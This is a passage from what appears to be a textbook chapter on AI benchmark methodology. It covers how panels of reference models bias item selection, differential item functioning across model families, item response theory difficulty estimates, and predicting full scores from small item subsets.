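Li measured the family effect directly in a further experiment. For each of seven model lines, Li compared a panel in which the line held four of eight seats with one in which it held a single seat. The replacement models came from other lines and had similar overall pass rates. Li scored only models that had never voted, using the other task format. On the test built by the panel with four seats for their line, models did 0.66 points worse relative to similar models from lines whose seats had not changed (95 percent interval 0.51 to 0.80). The effect was clear for six of the seven lines, at 0.33 to just under one point, but not for Mistral's.

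These effects are small by Li's standard, which set one point as the minimum for a material effect. They could reverse a near tie but not explain a ten-point lead. They probably arise because related models share weaknesses, so a panel dominated by one line collects items with differential item functioning (DIF) against that line. When the seats were spread more widely, the lines that gained a seat usually lost between 0.05 and 0.26 points. Li drew the panels at random, but builders choose theirs, and a panel of very similar models could have a larger effect.

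### What happened to the rankings on MMLU-Pro

A penalty of a few points matters most if it changes which model ranks higher. There is little sign of that on BigCodeBench-Hard, whose released version keeps 148 of the 1,140 original tasks. Li compared 11,628 pairs of models on both the full and hard tests. The model that led on the full test was behind on the hard one in 935 pairs, but none of these reversals was statistically clear. Random selections of 148 tasks typically reversed between 615 and 975 pairs.

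MMLU-Pro is a more interesting case because four of the eight models on its voting panel were from the Llama-2 line. Li identified 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions in MMLU-Pro. Archived MMLU answers are available for five of the eight panel models, though these are not the answers used in the vote. Relative to their accuracy on all MMLU questions, the five models did an average of 1.68 points worse on the questions kept in MMLU-Pro than systems with similar overall accuracy did. None of 53,130 groups of five comparable systems had an average loss that large.

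The results varied widely between models. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one point each and Yi-6B gained 1.06. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten answer options instead of four, the average loss was similar at 1.57 points, but about one in seven groups of comparable systems lost as much. The evidence that the panel members were penalised is therefore much stronger for the original wording than for the version people use.

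The order of the models also changed, but as in the AFLite experiments, many of the changes could be noise among models that were mostly guessing. Among the five panel models and 70 systems not derived from the panel, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order on the kept questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random sets with the same number of questions per subject. But the kept questions were so difficult that the 31 weakest unrelated systems scored between 24.2 and 27.3 percent, when guessing gives 25. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30 percent, Li found that 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range of 1 to 8 for random sets.

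To account for difficulty, Li constructed random sets with about as many hard questions in each subject as the kept set, using other systems' answers to estimate difficulty. Some of these sets also matched the kept set's distribution of correct answer letters. This matters when scores are near chance, because a model that favours option A when guessing does better on a test where A is often correct. The table shows how many pairs changed order. The ranges cover the middle 95 percent of the random sets. "Unrelated" systems are those not derived from a panel model.

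| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Changed order on the kept questions | Random sets, matched on subject | Also matched on difficulty | Also matched on answer letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated systems | 1,191 | 113 | 6–19 | 28–48 | 46–63 |
| Two unrelated systems, both scoring at least 30 percent | 241 | 3 | 0–4 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system | 770 | 315 | 1–9 | 6–18 | 34–44 |

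Difficulty and answer letters account for much of the reordering among unrelated systems, and unrelated systems scoring above the guessing range show no excess reordering. But about 41 percent of comparisons between Llama-2 descendants and unrelated systems changed order, several times the share in any matched set. When Li added descendants of the panel models to the comparison, 36 reversals were statistically clear, and in every one the system that fell behind was a non-voting descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, both of which had voted.

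We would expect this pattern from a family effect, but it doesn't prove one. Human reviewers removed more questions after the panel had voted, and the released data don't show whether the panel or the reviewers removed a given question. The matched sets were also up to about two points easier than the real one. Li chose some of the settings after seeing the systems' scores and therefore calls the matched analysis exploratory. Builders could settle much of this by publishing the panel's original votes on every question with the benchmark.

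### A filter that hardly changes the order

Some panel rules shrink a test considerably while barely changing how it ranks models. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) treats a question as easy only if all seven panel models answer it correctly with a confidence above 0.8. It removes nine in ten of these easy questions, along with near-duplicates and questions that the models can answer from the options alone. This cut the science test ARC by 69 percent, MMLU by 43 percent and CommonsenseQA by 34 percent. Among 11 models, only two pairs changed places across the three datasets, and these pairs had been 2.6 and 0.3 points apart before filtering.

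Removing questions that every panel member solved changes the scale of the members' scores but can't change their order. Each member loses the same number of correct answers, and all scores are then divided by the same smaller total. If every member solved the same 60 questions on a 100-question test, removing those leaves 40. Members with 90 and 80 correct answers keep 30 and 20, so their scores become 75 and 50 percent, and the gap between them grows from 10 to 25 percentage points.

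A model outside the panel can still benefit from the filter. Suppose it answered 85 of the 100 questions correctly, including 54 of the 60 that were removed. It then has 31 correct out of the remaining 40, or 77.5 percent, and overtakes the panel member that started with 90, because the filter removed six questions it got wrong and none that any panel member got wrong. With seven strong and varied models on the panel, an outsider of similar strength will rarely fail many questions that all of them solve, so the advantage is likely to be small. It could be larger for a weak outsider, and the two models that swapped places on ARC were the weakest, neither of them on the panel.

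### Questions written by models

Models also write test questions. A model might do better on its own questions because they cover subjects it knows well or use phrasing it handles easily. But a model asked for difficult questions may write ones that it can't answer. Unlike with a panel vote, evaluators can't predict whether this bias will raise or lower the model's score.

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) checked for it in a test about software versions. Each item asks whether a version number satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 but below 3", following the conventions of one of three software ecosystems. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote 60 of the 240 items from the same prompt, and the other 60 came from official software tests. To keep the models' mistakes out of the answer key, Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and kept only items on which two independently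 written programs agreed.

| Model tested | Accuracy on items from its own family | Accuracy on items from the other two families | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0 | 86.9 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4 | 81.7 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4 | 74.7 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4 | 74.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 72.2 | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 83.9 | −13.9 |

None of the positive differences was statistically significant. The only significant result was Gemini's lower accuracy on its own items. Chen and Liu conclude that there is no significant self-favouritism, which is correct but doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. With 60 items in one group and 120 in the other, and accuracy around 80 percent, a difference has to reach about 12 percentage points to be significant.

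The comparison also mixes a model's advantage on its own items with the difficulty of those items. Suppose every model scores 85 percent on items written by Claude and GPT models and 70 percent on items written by Gemini. The Claude and GPT models would then appear to have a 7.5-point advantage on their own items, because Gemini's harder items lower their average on the rest. Gemini would appear to have a 15-point disadvantage. The real results look fairly similar, so they may reflect the difficulty of Gemini's items more than any model's advantage or disadvantage on its own. To separate the two, we'd need to compare each model's scores on each family's items.

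Images generated by a model raise the same issue. Most of the image questions in Humanity's First Exam use images generated by Google's Gemini. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic advantage for Google's models, because other companies' models scored highest on these questions. That result rules out a large advantage, but not a small one, such as one that moved Google's models from third place to second.

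A more direct test is to rebuild the benchmark without one model family and see whether the results of other models in that family change. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) did this with a safety benchmark whose prompts are generated and selected with the help of four small development models. The score is the share of prompts that lead a tested model to give a harmful response, so lower is better. Removing the two Llama models from development lowered the score of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from 93.8 to 93.6 percent, and that of a specially hardened Llama model from 7.0 to 5.6 percent. Removing the Gemma model lowered the scores of two other Gemma models by 1.6 and 0.6 points. Only one of these four tested models changed rank, by one place.

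All four scores moved in the direction expected from a family effect. But the benchmark also becomes more effective overall as its builders use more development models, so removing any of them could lower the scores a little. In the full rankings, dropping a family changed the order of two or three of the 45 pairs of tested models, while rebuilding the benchmark with entirely new prompts changed four. Any family effect was therefore no larger than the ordinary variation between two versions of the same test.

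## Question difficulty estimated from model answers

Many evaluations use the answers from a pool of models both to decide which questions to keep and to estimate how difficult each question is. The simplest estimate is the share of models in the pool that failed the question, but that share falls when stronger models join the pool. In principle, item response theory avoids this problem by taking the models' abilities into account, so a question doesn't look hard merely because weak models attempted it. Shortened tests and scales that combine several benchmarks also rely on this theory, so its assumptions matter beyond any single benchmark.

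### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each model one number and each item one number. The probability P that a model answers an item correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, β (beta) is the item's difficulty and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. For a model with ability 1 and an item with difficulty 0, P = 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the item's difficulty is also 1, P is 0.5. The odds of a correct answer are P / (1 − P), and their natural logarithm is exactly θ − β. Abilities and difficulties therefore share a unit, called the logit.

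The two-parameter model adds a number a for each item, its discrimination, and writes the difficulty as b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Discrimination (a) determines how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 2 and the item's difficulty is 0, models with abilities of 1 and −1 have 88 and 12 percent chances of answering correctly. If a is 0.5, their chances are 62 and 38 percent.

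Under the Rasch model, the ability estimate for an AI model on a given test depends only on how many items it answers correctly. The two-parameter model weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, so solving an item with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much as solving one with 0.5. These weights come from the reference pool, so a different pool can change the ranking of the target models.

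### Fixing the zero

Adding 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty β changes neither the differences θ − β nor the predicted probabilities. The answers alone therefore can't determine where zero lies on the scale, however many there are, so evaluators have to set it by convention. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) requires the abilities of its nine reference models to add up to zero. Other evaluators assume that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero.

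Setting the pool's average ability to zero ties the scale to the pool. Suppose three models in the pool have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0.5. If a model with an ability of 2 replaces the weakest one, the average rises to 1. Resetting the average to zero lowers every ability and difficulty by 1, so the item's difficulty becomes −0.5. The differences between abilities and difficulties stay the same, so the item is no easier for any model than before.

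The unit is also arbitrary in the two-parameter model, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations changes no prediction. If evaluators set the unit so that the pool's abilities have a standard deviation of one, a more varied pool makes each unit larger. These changes have the form a·s + b and cause errors only when someone compares numbers from two separate fits without first putting them on the same scale.

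### Specific objectivity

In the Rasch model, groups of different ability give the same item difficulties, apart from a common shift. This property is called specific objectivity. The table shows why it holds, using two items with difficulties of 0 and 1 and two pools that follow the formula exactly.

| Pool | Pass rate on the easier item | Pass rate on the harder item | Gap in percentage points | Odds on the easier item divided by odds on the harder one |
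|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with an ability of 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 2.72 |
| Models with an ability of 3 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 | 2.72 |

The gap in pass rates between the two items depends heavily on the pool, but the ratio of the odds doesn't. With difficulties of 0 and 1, the logarithm of that ratio is (θ − 0) − (θ − 1), which is 1 for any θ. Ability cancels out of any comparison between items, and difficulty cancels out of any comparison between models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, describes the benefit as test-free comparison of models and subject-free calibration of items. In the two-parameter model, the cancellation is incomplete because the log-odds gap between two models is the item's discrimination, a, times their difference in ability. The gap therefore varies from item to item, although the stronger model stays ahead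 on all of them.

The cancellation holds only if real models behave as the formula predicts. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the conditions for treating ability estimates as independent of the population:

- The statistical model must include the right number of separate abilities.
- Once ability is accounted for, success on one item must not make success on another more likely. Several questions about one reading passage can violate this.
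- Each item must follow the assumed curve.
- Items must work alike for different groups of test takers.

Evaluators can check some of this more directly for AI models than examiners can for people. A person remembers a question, but a model can answer it many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so evaluators can estimate P for each model and item from the repeated answers.

The evidence on whether one ability is enough is mixed. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. On 21 of them, a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity favoured a one-parameter model over a two-parameter model. Most of these fits used answers from only 12 AI models, though, which is little data for estimating a second parameter per item. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark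 Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) used answers from thousands of AI models and chose the number of dimensions by how well they predicted held-out answers. The number chosen was between 8 and 128, depending on the benchmark. These dimensions needn't correspond to recognisable skills, but they show that success on an item depends on more than a single ability and a single difficulty.

### How a reference pool can break the conditions

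Educational testers developed item response theory (IRT) for groups of people much larger than most AI reference pools. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools under three common IRT models, using 18,000 simulated conditions based on the items and ability distributions of six widely used benchmarks. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks could produce unreliable item estimates and rankings when the set of AI models was small or its abilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

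Small pools of models give imprecise estimates of difficulty. If 12 models each answer an item once and each has a 50 percent chance of success, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 0.58 logits. Two such items would have to differ by about 1.6 logits for the difference to be clear. If each model answers 32 times, the standard error falls to about 0.10, but the estimate describes the item's difficulty only for those 12 models. A model that lacks a particular fact will probably fail all 32 times, and the extra attempts don't show whether other models lack it too.

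Near-copies of a model make a pool of models look larger than it is. Suppose four unrelated models have equal ability, and two solve item A and two solve item B. If a fifth model of the same ability solves only A, three of five models have solved A and two have solved B, so B appears about 0.8 logits harder. If six near-copies replace the fifth model, eight of ten models solve A and two solve B, and the gap grows to 2.8 logits. The fitting program treats the six copies as separate evidence, so it also reports too small a margin of error.

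Items that every model in the pool solves, or none does, have no finite difficulty estimate, because the fit to the data keeps improving as the estimate moves towards minus or plus infinity. Some builders drop these items. Others, including Sun and colleagues, assume in advance that difficulties follow a normal distribution. This keeps the estimates finite, but those for extreme items then depend largely on the assumption. Wang and colleagues point out that an average pass rate can hide the problem. If eight of nine models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the average of 89 percent looks moderate, but the item's difficulty can't be determined. They keep an item only if at least one model in their panel passes it in 20 to 80 percent of attempts.

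The number of questions with extreme difficulty estimates depends mainly on how much the models in the pool vary in ability. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a retitled version of the *RankLLM* paper, examined this with a graph method instead of IRT. With 30 models of all sizes, fewer than 3 percent of questions had extreme estimates. A pool of only large models made 58 percent of the questions look too easy, while pools of only small or only medium-sized models each made over 30 percent look impossible. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a similar failure when language models stand in for students in trials of new test questions. If the simulated students are too alike, the difficulty estimates are too close together and become unreliable, especially for easy questions.

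Zhang and colleagues also asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. Estimates from the mixed pool matched the people's consensus on 90 percent of pairs, compared with 38.6 to 64.3 percent for pools of one size. A one-parameter IRT (Rasch) model fitted to the mixed pool matched on only 50 percent, while counting failures matched on 62.9 percent. When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model should put questions in the same order as the failure counts, so this gap probably comes from the treatment of ties or from the fitting procedure, and is not good evidence against IRT.

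A pool can also be too weak for the model it is meant to help measure. Wang and colleagues assume that the abilities in their panel cover the range of the models to be tested, but acknowledge that future models may fall outside that range. A model's answer is most informative about its ability when that ability equals the item's difficulty. An item 3 logits too easy gives less than a fifth as much information, and one 5 logits too easy gives less than a thirtieth. A very strong model solves nearly every item, so evaluators learn little except that it is strong.

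The Dynamic Boundary Evaluation method generates new items that the target model passes about half the time. The reference panel then answers these items, which places them on the existing scale. This works best for targets only slightly beyond the panel. If a new item's difficulty is 3 logits above the strongest panel member's ability, that member should pass about two of its 40 attempts. At 5 logits, it would pass about one in 150, so 40 attempts would usually produce no passes. The item would suit the target well, but the panel's answers would give little information about how difficult it is.

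The same concern applies to very hard items in an ordinary benchmark. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) fitted a two-parameter model with partial credit to 820 problems. The strongest AI system they report has an ability of about 1.63, while the middle 90 percent of item difficulties run from about −3.3 to 10.3. They reasonably take this as a sign that the benchmark is far from saturated. But an item's difficulty here is the ability at which the expected score is one half, so a value of 10 is extrapolated from low scores and may not predict how a much stronger system would do.

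### Stability checks that came out well

The usual check is to remove a model from the pool, estimate everything again and see what changes. Patel and colleagues did this for each of the 47 configurations they report, where a configuration is one model run with particular settings, such as a high or low limit on its reasoning. They refitted all the item parameters without that configuration, then scored it with the new parameters. The median change in estimated ability was 0.024 logits and the largest was 0.063, on a leaderboard that spans about 3 logits. A typical 95 percent margin of error is about ±0.05 logits. A configuration's own answers therefore had almost no influence on its score, which is good evidence against a large participation effect.

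The check can't rule out a family effect, because when the team left out one configuration, others of the same model usually remained. The 47 configurations come from only 22 models. One part of the study ran 11 models at several reasoning levels, for 35 configurations in all, and one Gemma model appears at three levels of numerical precision.

Sun and colleagues similarly checked the 21 benchmarks for which they had run their own 12 models. They removed one model at a time and compared the new question difficulties with the originals. The average correlation was at least 0.972 on every benchmark, and the lowest from any single removal was 0.914, on a logic task about ordering three objects. They conclude that 12 models are enough for stable estimates.

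High correlations are almost unavoidable in this comparison, however, because 11 of the 12 models contribute to both sets of difficulties. If the models' answers were unrelated, so that no question was generally harder than another, the average failure rates from 11 models would still have an expected correlation of about 0.957 (the square root of 11/12) with those from all 12. The 0.972 average is only slightly higher than that, though most of the benchmarks had averages above 0.99.

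As a harder test, Zhang and colleagues removed up to half of their 30 models at once, chosen at random, and did this 50 times for each number removed. The last column gives the same rough comparison for answers with nothing in common.

| Models removed from 30 | Average correlation with the original question difficulties | Expected correlation of average failure rates if answers had nothing in common |
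|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.816 |
| 15 | 0.938 | 0.707 |

The result for 15 models is by far the most convincing. Half the pool was enough to recover most of the question order, and the ranking of the models was even more stable, with a correlation of 0.993. Choosing models by type instead of at random could have a larger effect. Difficulties estimated only from models with downloadable weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the full pool's, compared with 0.78 for those estimated only from proprietary models.

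### Why removing one model says little about a new kind

Suppose a pool has four families of three equally able models, and all three members of one family fail an item that the other nine models solve. The odds of success are 9 to 3. If we remove one of the failing models, the odds become 9 to 2, and the item's estimated difficulty falls by only 0.4 logits. If we remove all three, every remaining model solves the item, and its difficulty has no finite estimate. Leaving out one model at a time would make the estimate look fairly stable, even though it depends entirely on a single family.

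Search researchers had the same problem with their leave-out tests, and responded by removing everything that one organisation had contributed. Zhang and colleagues instead removed models at random. Their pool included several Llama, Qwen and Yi models, so a random half would usually still contain relatives of the removed models. In Sun and colleagues' pool, only four of the 12 models had no close relative. Of the other eight, three came from Alibaba's Qwen team, two came from the GLM line, and three were Llama models or derived from one.

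Removing a whole model family from the pool is a better test, but it only simulates a new model that differs from the pool as much as existing families differ from each other. It doesn't simulate a target model that can run programs when no model in the pool could. A stability check can show that difficulty estimates are consistent within the pool, which is necessary for a useful difficulty scale, but not that the same questions would be difficult for a model built in another way.

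### Items that favour one family

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if models from one group are more likely to solve it than equally able models from another. A difference in raw pass rates isn't enough to show DIF, because one group may simply be stronger. In the Rasch model, an item with DIF has a different difficulty for each group. If an item's difficulty is −0.5 for one model family and 0.5 for another, a model with an ability of 0 has a 62 percent chance of solving it if it's from the first family and a 38 percent chance if it's from the second.

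Zheng and Yang tested whether such items affect rankings. They used published answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks and studied five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They divided the models by owner, meaning the person or organisation that published them:

1. They put all of an owner's models in the same half of the data, which gave two halves with no owner in common.
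2. With the answers from one half, they adjusted for the models' abilities without using family labels. They then estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each family than this adjustment predicted. An item's DIF was the gap between the family it favoured most and the one it favoured least.
3. They grouped the items by subject or task and by easiness, and kept the half of each group with the least DIF. Weights restored each group's original share of the test.
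4. They scored the models in the other half on these items, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

This owner-disjoint scoring removes the participation effect, because no model is scored on items chosen using its own answers or those of its owner's other models. The selection still uses answers from related models with other owners. For example, Llama models appear in both halves.

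Zheng and Yang focused on near ties, defined as pairs of models from different owners and families whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other. Shortening a test reverses some near ties by chance, so they also drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of items from each group. Tau is Kendall's tau between the rankings on the full test and on the low-DIF items.

| Benchmark | Tau | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Difference in points |
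|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of all comparisons between families reversed. But on the first four benchmarks, more near ties reversed on the low-DIF set than on any of the 1,000 random sets. On MMLU-Pro, close to half of the near ties reversed, so using the full test to predict which of two near-tied models led on the low-DIF items was hardly better than guessing.

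WinoGrande showed no excess reversals. It is by far the shortest of the five tests, with 1,267 items, so half of it has too few items to reliably separate models less than a point apart. Even random halves reversed about a third of the near ties. Some WinoGrande items still consistently favoured particular families, so DIF can be present without changing rankings more than sampling noise does.

Differences between families explain only part of the excess in the other four. Near-tied models from the same family also changed places more often on low-DIF items than on random ones, by 10.2 to 10.5 points. The increase was a further 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for models from different families. About a third to three fifths of the extra reversals would therefore have occurred even between models from the same family, perhaps because selecting for low DIF also changes the mix of skills in the test.

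The pattern was robust in most other respects. It held under nine changes to the set of models, including removing each family in turn, and after controlling for how well the items separated strong models from weak ones. With a different method of adjusting for ability, the excess was smaller, at 7.5 to 23.1 points, but still clear in the same four benchmarks. The DIF estimates were only moderately reproducible. When the owners were split into two halves, 31.5 to 38.5 percent of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

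On the low-DIF items, each family's average score rose on at least one benchmark and fell on at least one other. This is evidence against the idea that current benchmarks favour one family, such as Llama, in general.

Zheng and Yang's results suggest which conclusions are most likely to change when a reference pool influences the choice of items, although they didn't compare benchmarks built with different pools. They deliberately selected items for low differential item functioning (DIF), so an ordinary change of pool would probably reverse fewer near ties than their selection did. Even so, a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that one model is better, while the broad order of a large set of models is fairly reliable.

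### Equal scores from different answers

Two models can have almost the same score and still succeed on very different items. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. It extended the Rasch model by placing models and items on a shared two-dimensional map. The farther a model is from an item, the more its predicted chance of solving that item falls below what its overall ability and the item's difficulty would suggest.

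A small model based on Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 3,253 items, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 3,239. Their totals differed by only 14, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two models was right. Any method that chose or weighted items differently could easily give them clearly different scores.

Much of the map's structure came from the answer key. On a task about working out who is telling the truth, items whose correct answer was "Yes" lay in one area and those whose answer was "No" in another. The model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. BgGPT may have answered "Yes" every time and Hebrew-Gemma "No", so their similar scores of 49 and 51 percent may not reflect similar ability.

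Luo and colleagues estimated how much tendencies of this kind raised or lowered each model's scores across all tasks, then removed that effect. The Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These are extreme cases; the median model moved 61 places, or 22 when the statistical model allowed the tendencies to differ between tasks.

The adjusted ranking can't be assumed to be the true one. A separate experiment with 17 models compared two ways of finding a model's choice on multiple-choice questions. One used the probability the model assigned to each option's letter, and the other used the full text of each option without letters. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98. Adjusting the letter-based scores for answer tendencies lowered it to 0.88. If the adjustment had only removed an artefact of the letters, the rankings should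 have become more alike.

### Bias or a difference in skill

An item can show DIF without being unfair. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, an item that doesn't fit a single scale of ability may be faulty, for example because its answer key is wrong or its answer leaked into training data, or it may be sound but require a skill that only some models have. Faulty items are common enough to be worth looking for. The lab's chapter describes a study of nine benchmarks that used misfit to flag suspicious questions. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the top 50 flagged questions were invalid.

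The statistics alone can't separate these causes, partly because "equal ability" depends on what else is in the test. Suppose a test has 80 arithmetic questions and 20 law questions. One family solves 80 percent of the arithmetic and 40 percent of the law, and another solves 70 percent of the arithmetic and 80 percent of the law. Both get 72 questions right, so they count as equally able. The gap between them is 10 points on arithmetic and 40 on law, so the law questions seem to have the DIF. If the test had 80 law questions and 20 arithmetic ones, any gap between two families with equal totals would be four times as large on arithmetic, because it would have a quarter as many questions, and the arithmetic questions would seem to have the DIF.

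Zheng and Yang reduce this problem by adjusting for many dimensions of ability instead of one total score. Their adjustment might still miss some real skills. It might also absorb real differences between model families, since a dimension learned from thousands of models could partly reflect which family a model belongs to. So they don't call their low-DIF items a better test or recommend deleting the rest.

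The researchers also looked for features of the questions that might explain why some items favour particular model families. Two language models labelled 250 pairs of items for features such as whether they involved space or time. Each pair contained an item with high differential item functioning (DIF) and a similar item with less. No feature clearly distinguished the two kinds. The labels were broad and nobody had checked them against human experts' judgements, so a narrower explanation could still exist. For now, there is no known common feature that benchmark builders could avoid to keep such items out.

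Whether a difference is bias depends on what the evaluation is for. If a model handles "Yes" questions better than "No" questions, that is a defect for users who will ask it yes-or-no questions, but it mostly distorts the score for users who will ask for written explanations. Even if the law questions strongly favour one model family, they belong in a test of general knowledge, though not in a test of arithmetic. Builders can decide which skills the test should cover before they see which models benefit, then check items with high differential item functioning (DIF) for faults instead of deleting them automatically. Automatic deletion would also tie the test more closely to the reference pool, because an item that favours none of five existing families may still favour a sixth.

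## Predicting a full benchmark score from a few questions

Large benchmarks are expensive to run. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, cite 4,200 hours of GPU time for evaluating a single 176-billion-parameter model on HELM, a collection of many tasks. Developers may also want to repeat an evaluation on every saved version of a model during training. Benchmark prediction cuts the cost by running a few items and using other models' answers to estimate the rest:

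1. Evaluators collect a reference pool's answers to every item.
2. They choose a small subset, often 20 to 100 items.
3. They run the target model on that subset only.
4. They estimate its full score from its own answers and the pool's.

The pool can affect the choice of items and the final estimate. But evaluators can check the full score, unlike an item's difficulty, by running the remaining items.

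### Representative items

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, noticed that models' confidence in the correct answer often rises and falls together on pairs of items. If that holds for all models, running both items is redundant. Their method has four steps:

1. For each pair of items, they calculate how strongly the reference models' confidence in the correct answers is correlated.
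2. A clustering algorithm groups strongly correlated items and picks the item in each group that best matches the others.
3. Each chosen item gets a weight equal to its group's share of the benchmark.
4. The target's score is the weighted average of its confidence in the correct answers to the chosen items.

Across 87 combinations of models and prompts, subsets of 1 to 30 such items ranked the targets better than random subsets did. Vivek and colleagues don't propose replacing full benchmarks, and they warn that the method can fail for targets whose answers don't follow the reference models' correlations.

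tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, groups items by their estimated IRT parameters instead. It reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. Besides taking a weighted average, it can estimate the target's abilities from those 100 answers and predict its chance of solving each of the other questions. The version called gp-IRT blends the two estimates:

score = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × IRT prediction

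The weight λ (lambda) grows when the IRT predictions have been inaccurate on held-out reference models. It therefore can't adjust for errors that arise only with a new kind of target.

### When an item stops representing its group

In this invented example, each of three reference models gets Q1 to Q4 all right or all wrong, and gets Q5 and Q6 both right or both wrong. Q1 represents the first group with a weight of 4/6, and Q5 represents the second with a weight of 2/6.

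| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | True score | Estimate from Q1 and Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 67% | 67% |
| Reference 2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 33% | 33% |
| Reference 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% | 100% |
| Target T | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 67% | 67% |
| Target U | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 33% | 67% |
| Target V | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 83% | 33% |

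The estimate is exactly right for T, which shares the pool's pattern of errors. V is the best of the three targets but gets the lowest estimate, because its one mistake counts as four. Two randomly chosen questions would also give a rough estimate, but it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Of the 15 possible pairs, ten would give V 100 percent and five 50 percent, which averages to its true score of 83 percent.

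Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, looked for this mismatch on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. They mapped the items using the reference models' answers, then mapped them again using the target models' answers. The average distance from an item to its representative rose from 10.09 to 12.48. Some increase was inevitable because the algorithm chose the representatives to fit the first map. The researchers had split the models into reference and target groups at random, so a pool of reference models can overstate how well its chosen items represent the rest even when the target models are of the same general kind.

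### Regression on a random subset

A simpler approach is to choose items at random instead of looking for representative ones. Evaluators draw, say, 50 items and record each reference model's answers to them and its full score. They then fit a regression that predicts the full score from the 50 answers, and apply it to the target model's answers.

A simplified version with one predictor, the share of the 50 items a model got right, shows why this method can work well for models like those in the pool but badly for much stronger ones. Suppose the pool's full scores average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and subset scores typically miss the full score by about 7 points. Most of the variation in subset scores is then noise, so the best regression moves the estimate only a third of the way from 50 towards the subset score. For models like those in the pool, this cuts the typical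 error from about 7 points to 4. But a target model with a full score of 80 percent will get about 80 percent of the subset right and receive an estimate of about 60.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 83 to 448 models per benchmark. In the interpolation test, a random three quarters of the models formed the reference pool and the rest were targets. In the extrapolation test, the weaker half formed the pool and the top 30 percent were targets. The team repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points across all benchmarks.

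| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Similar targets, 200 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| The same, with the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
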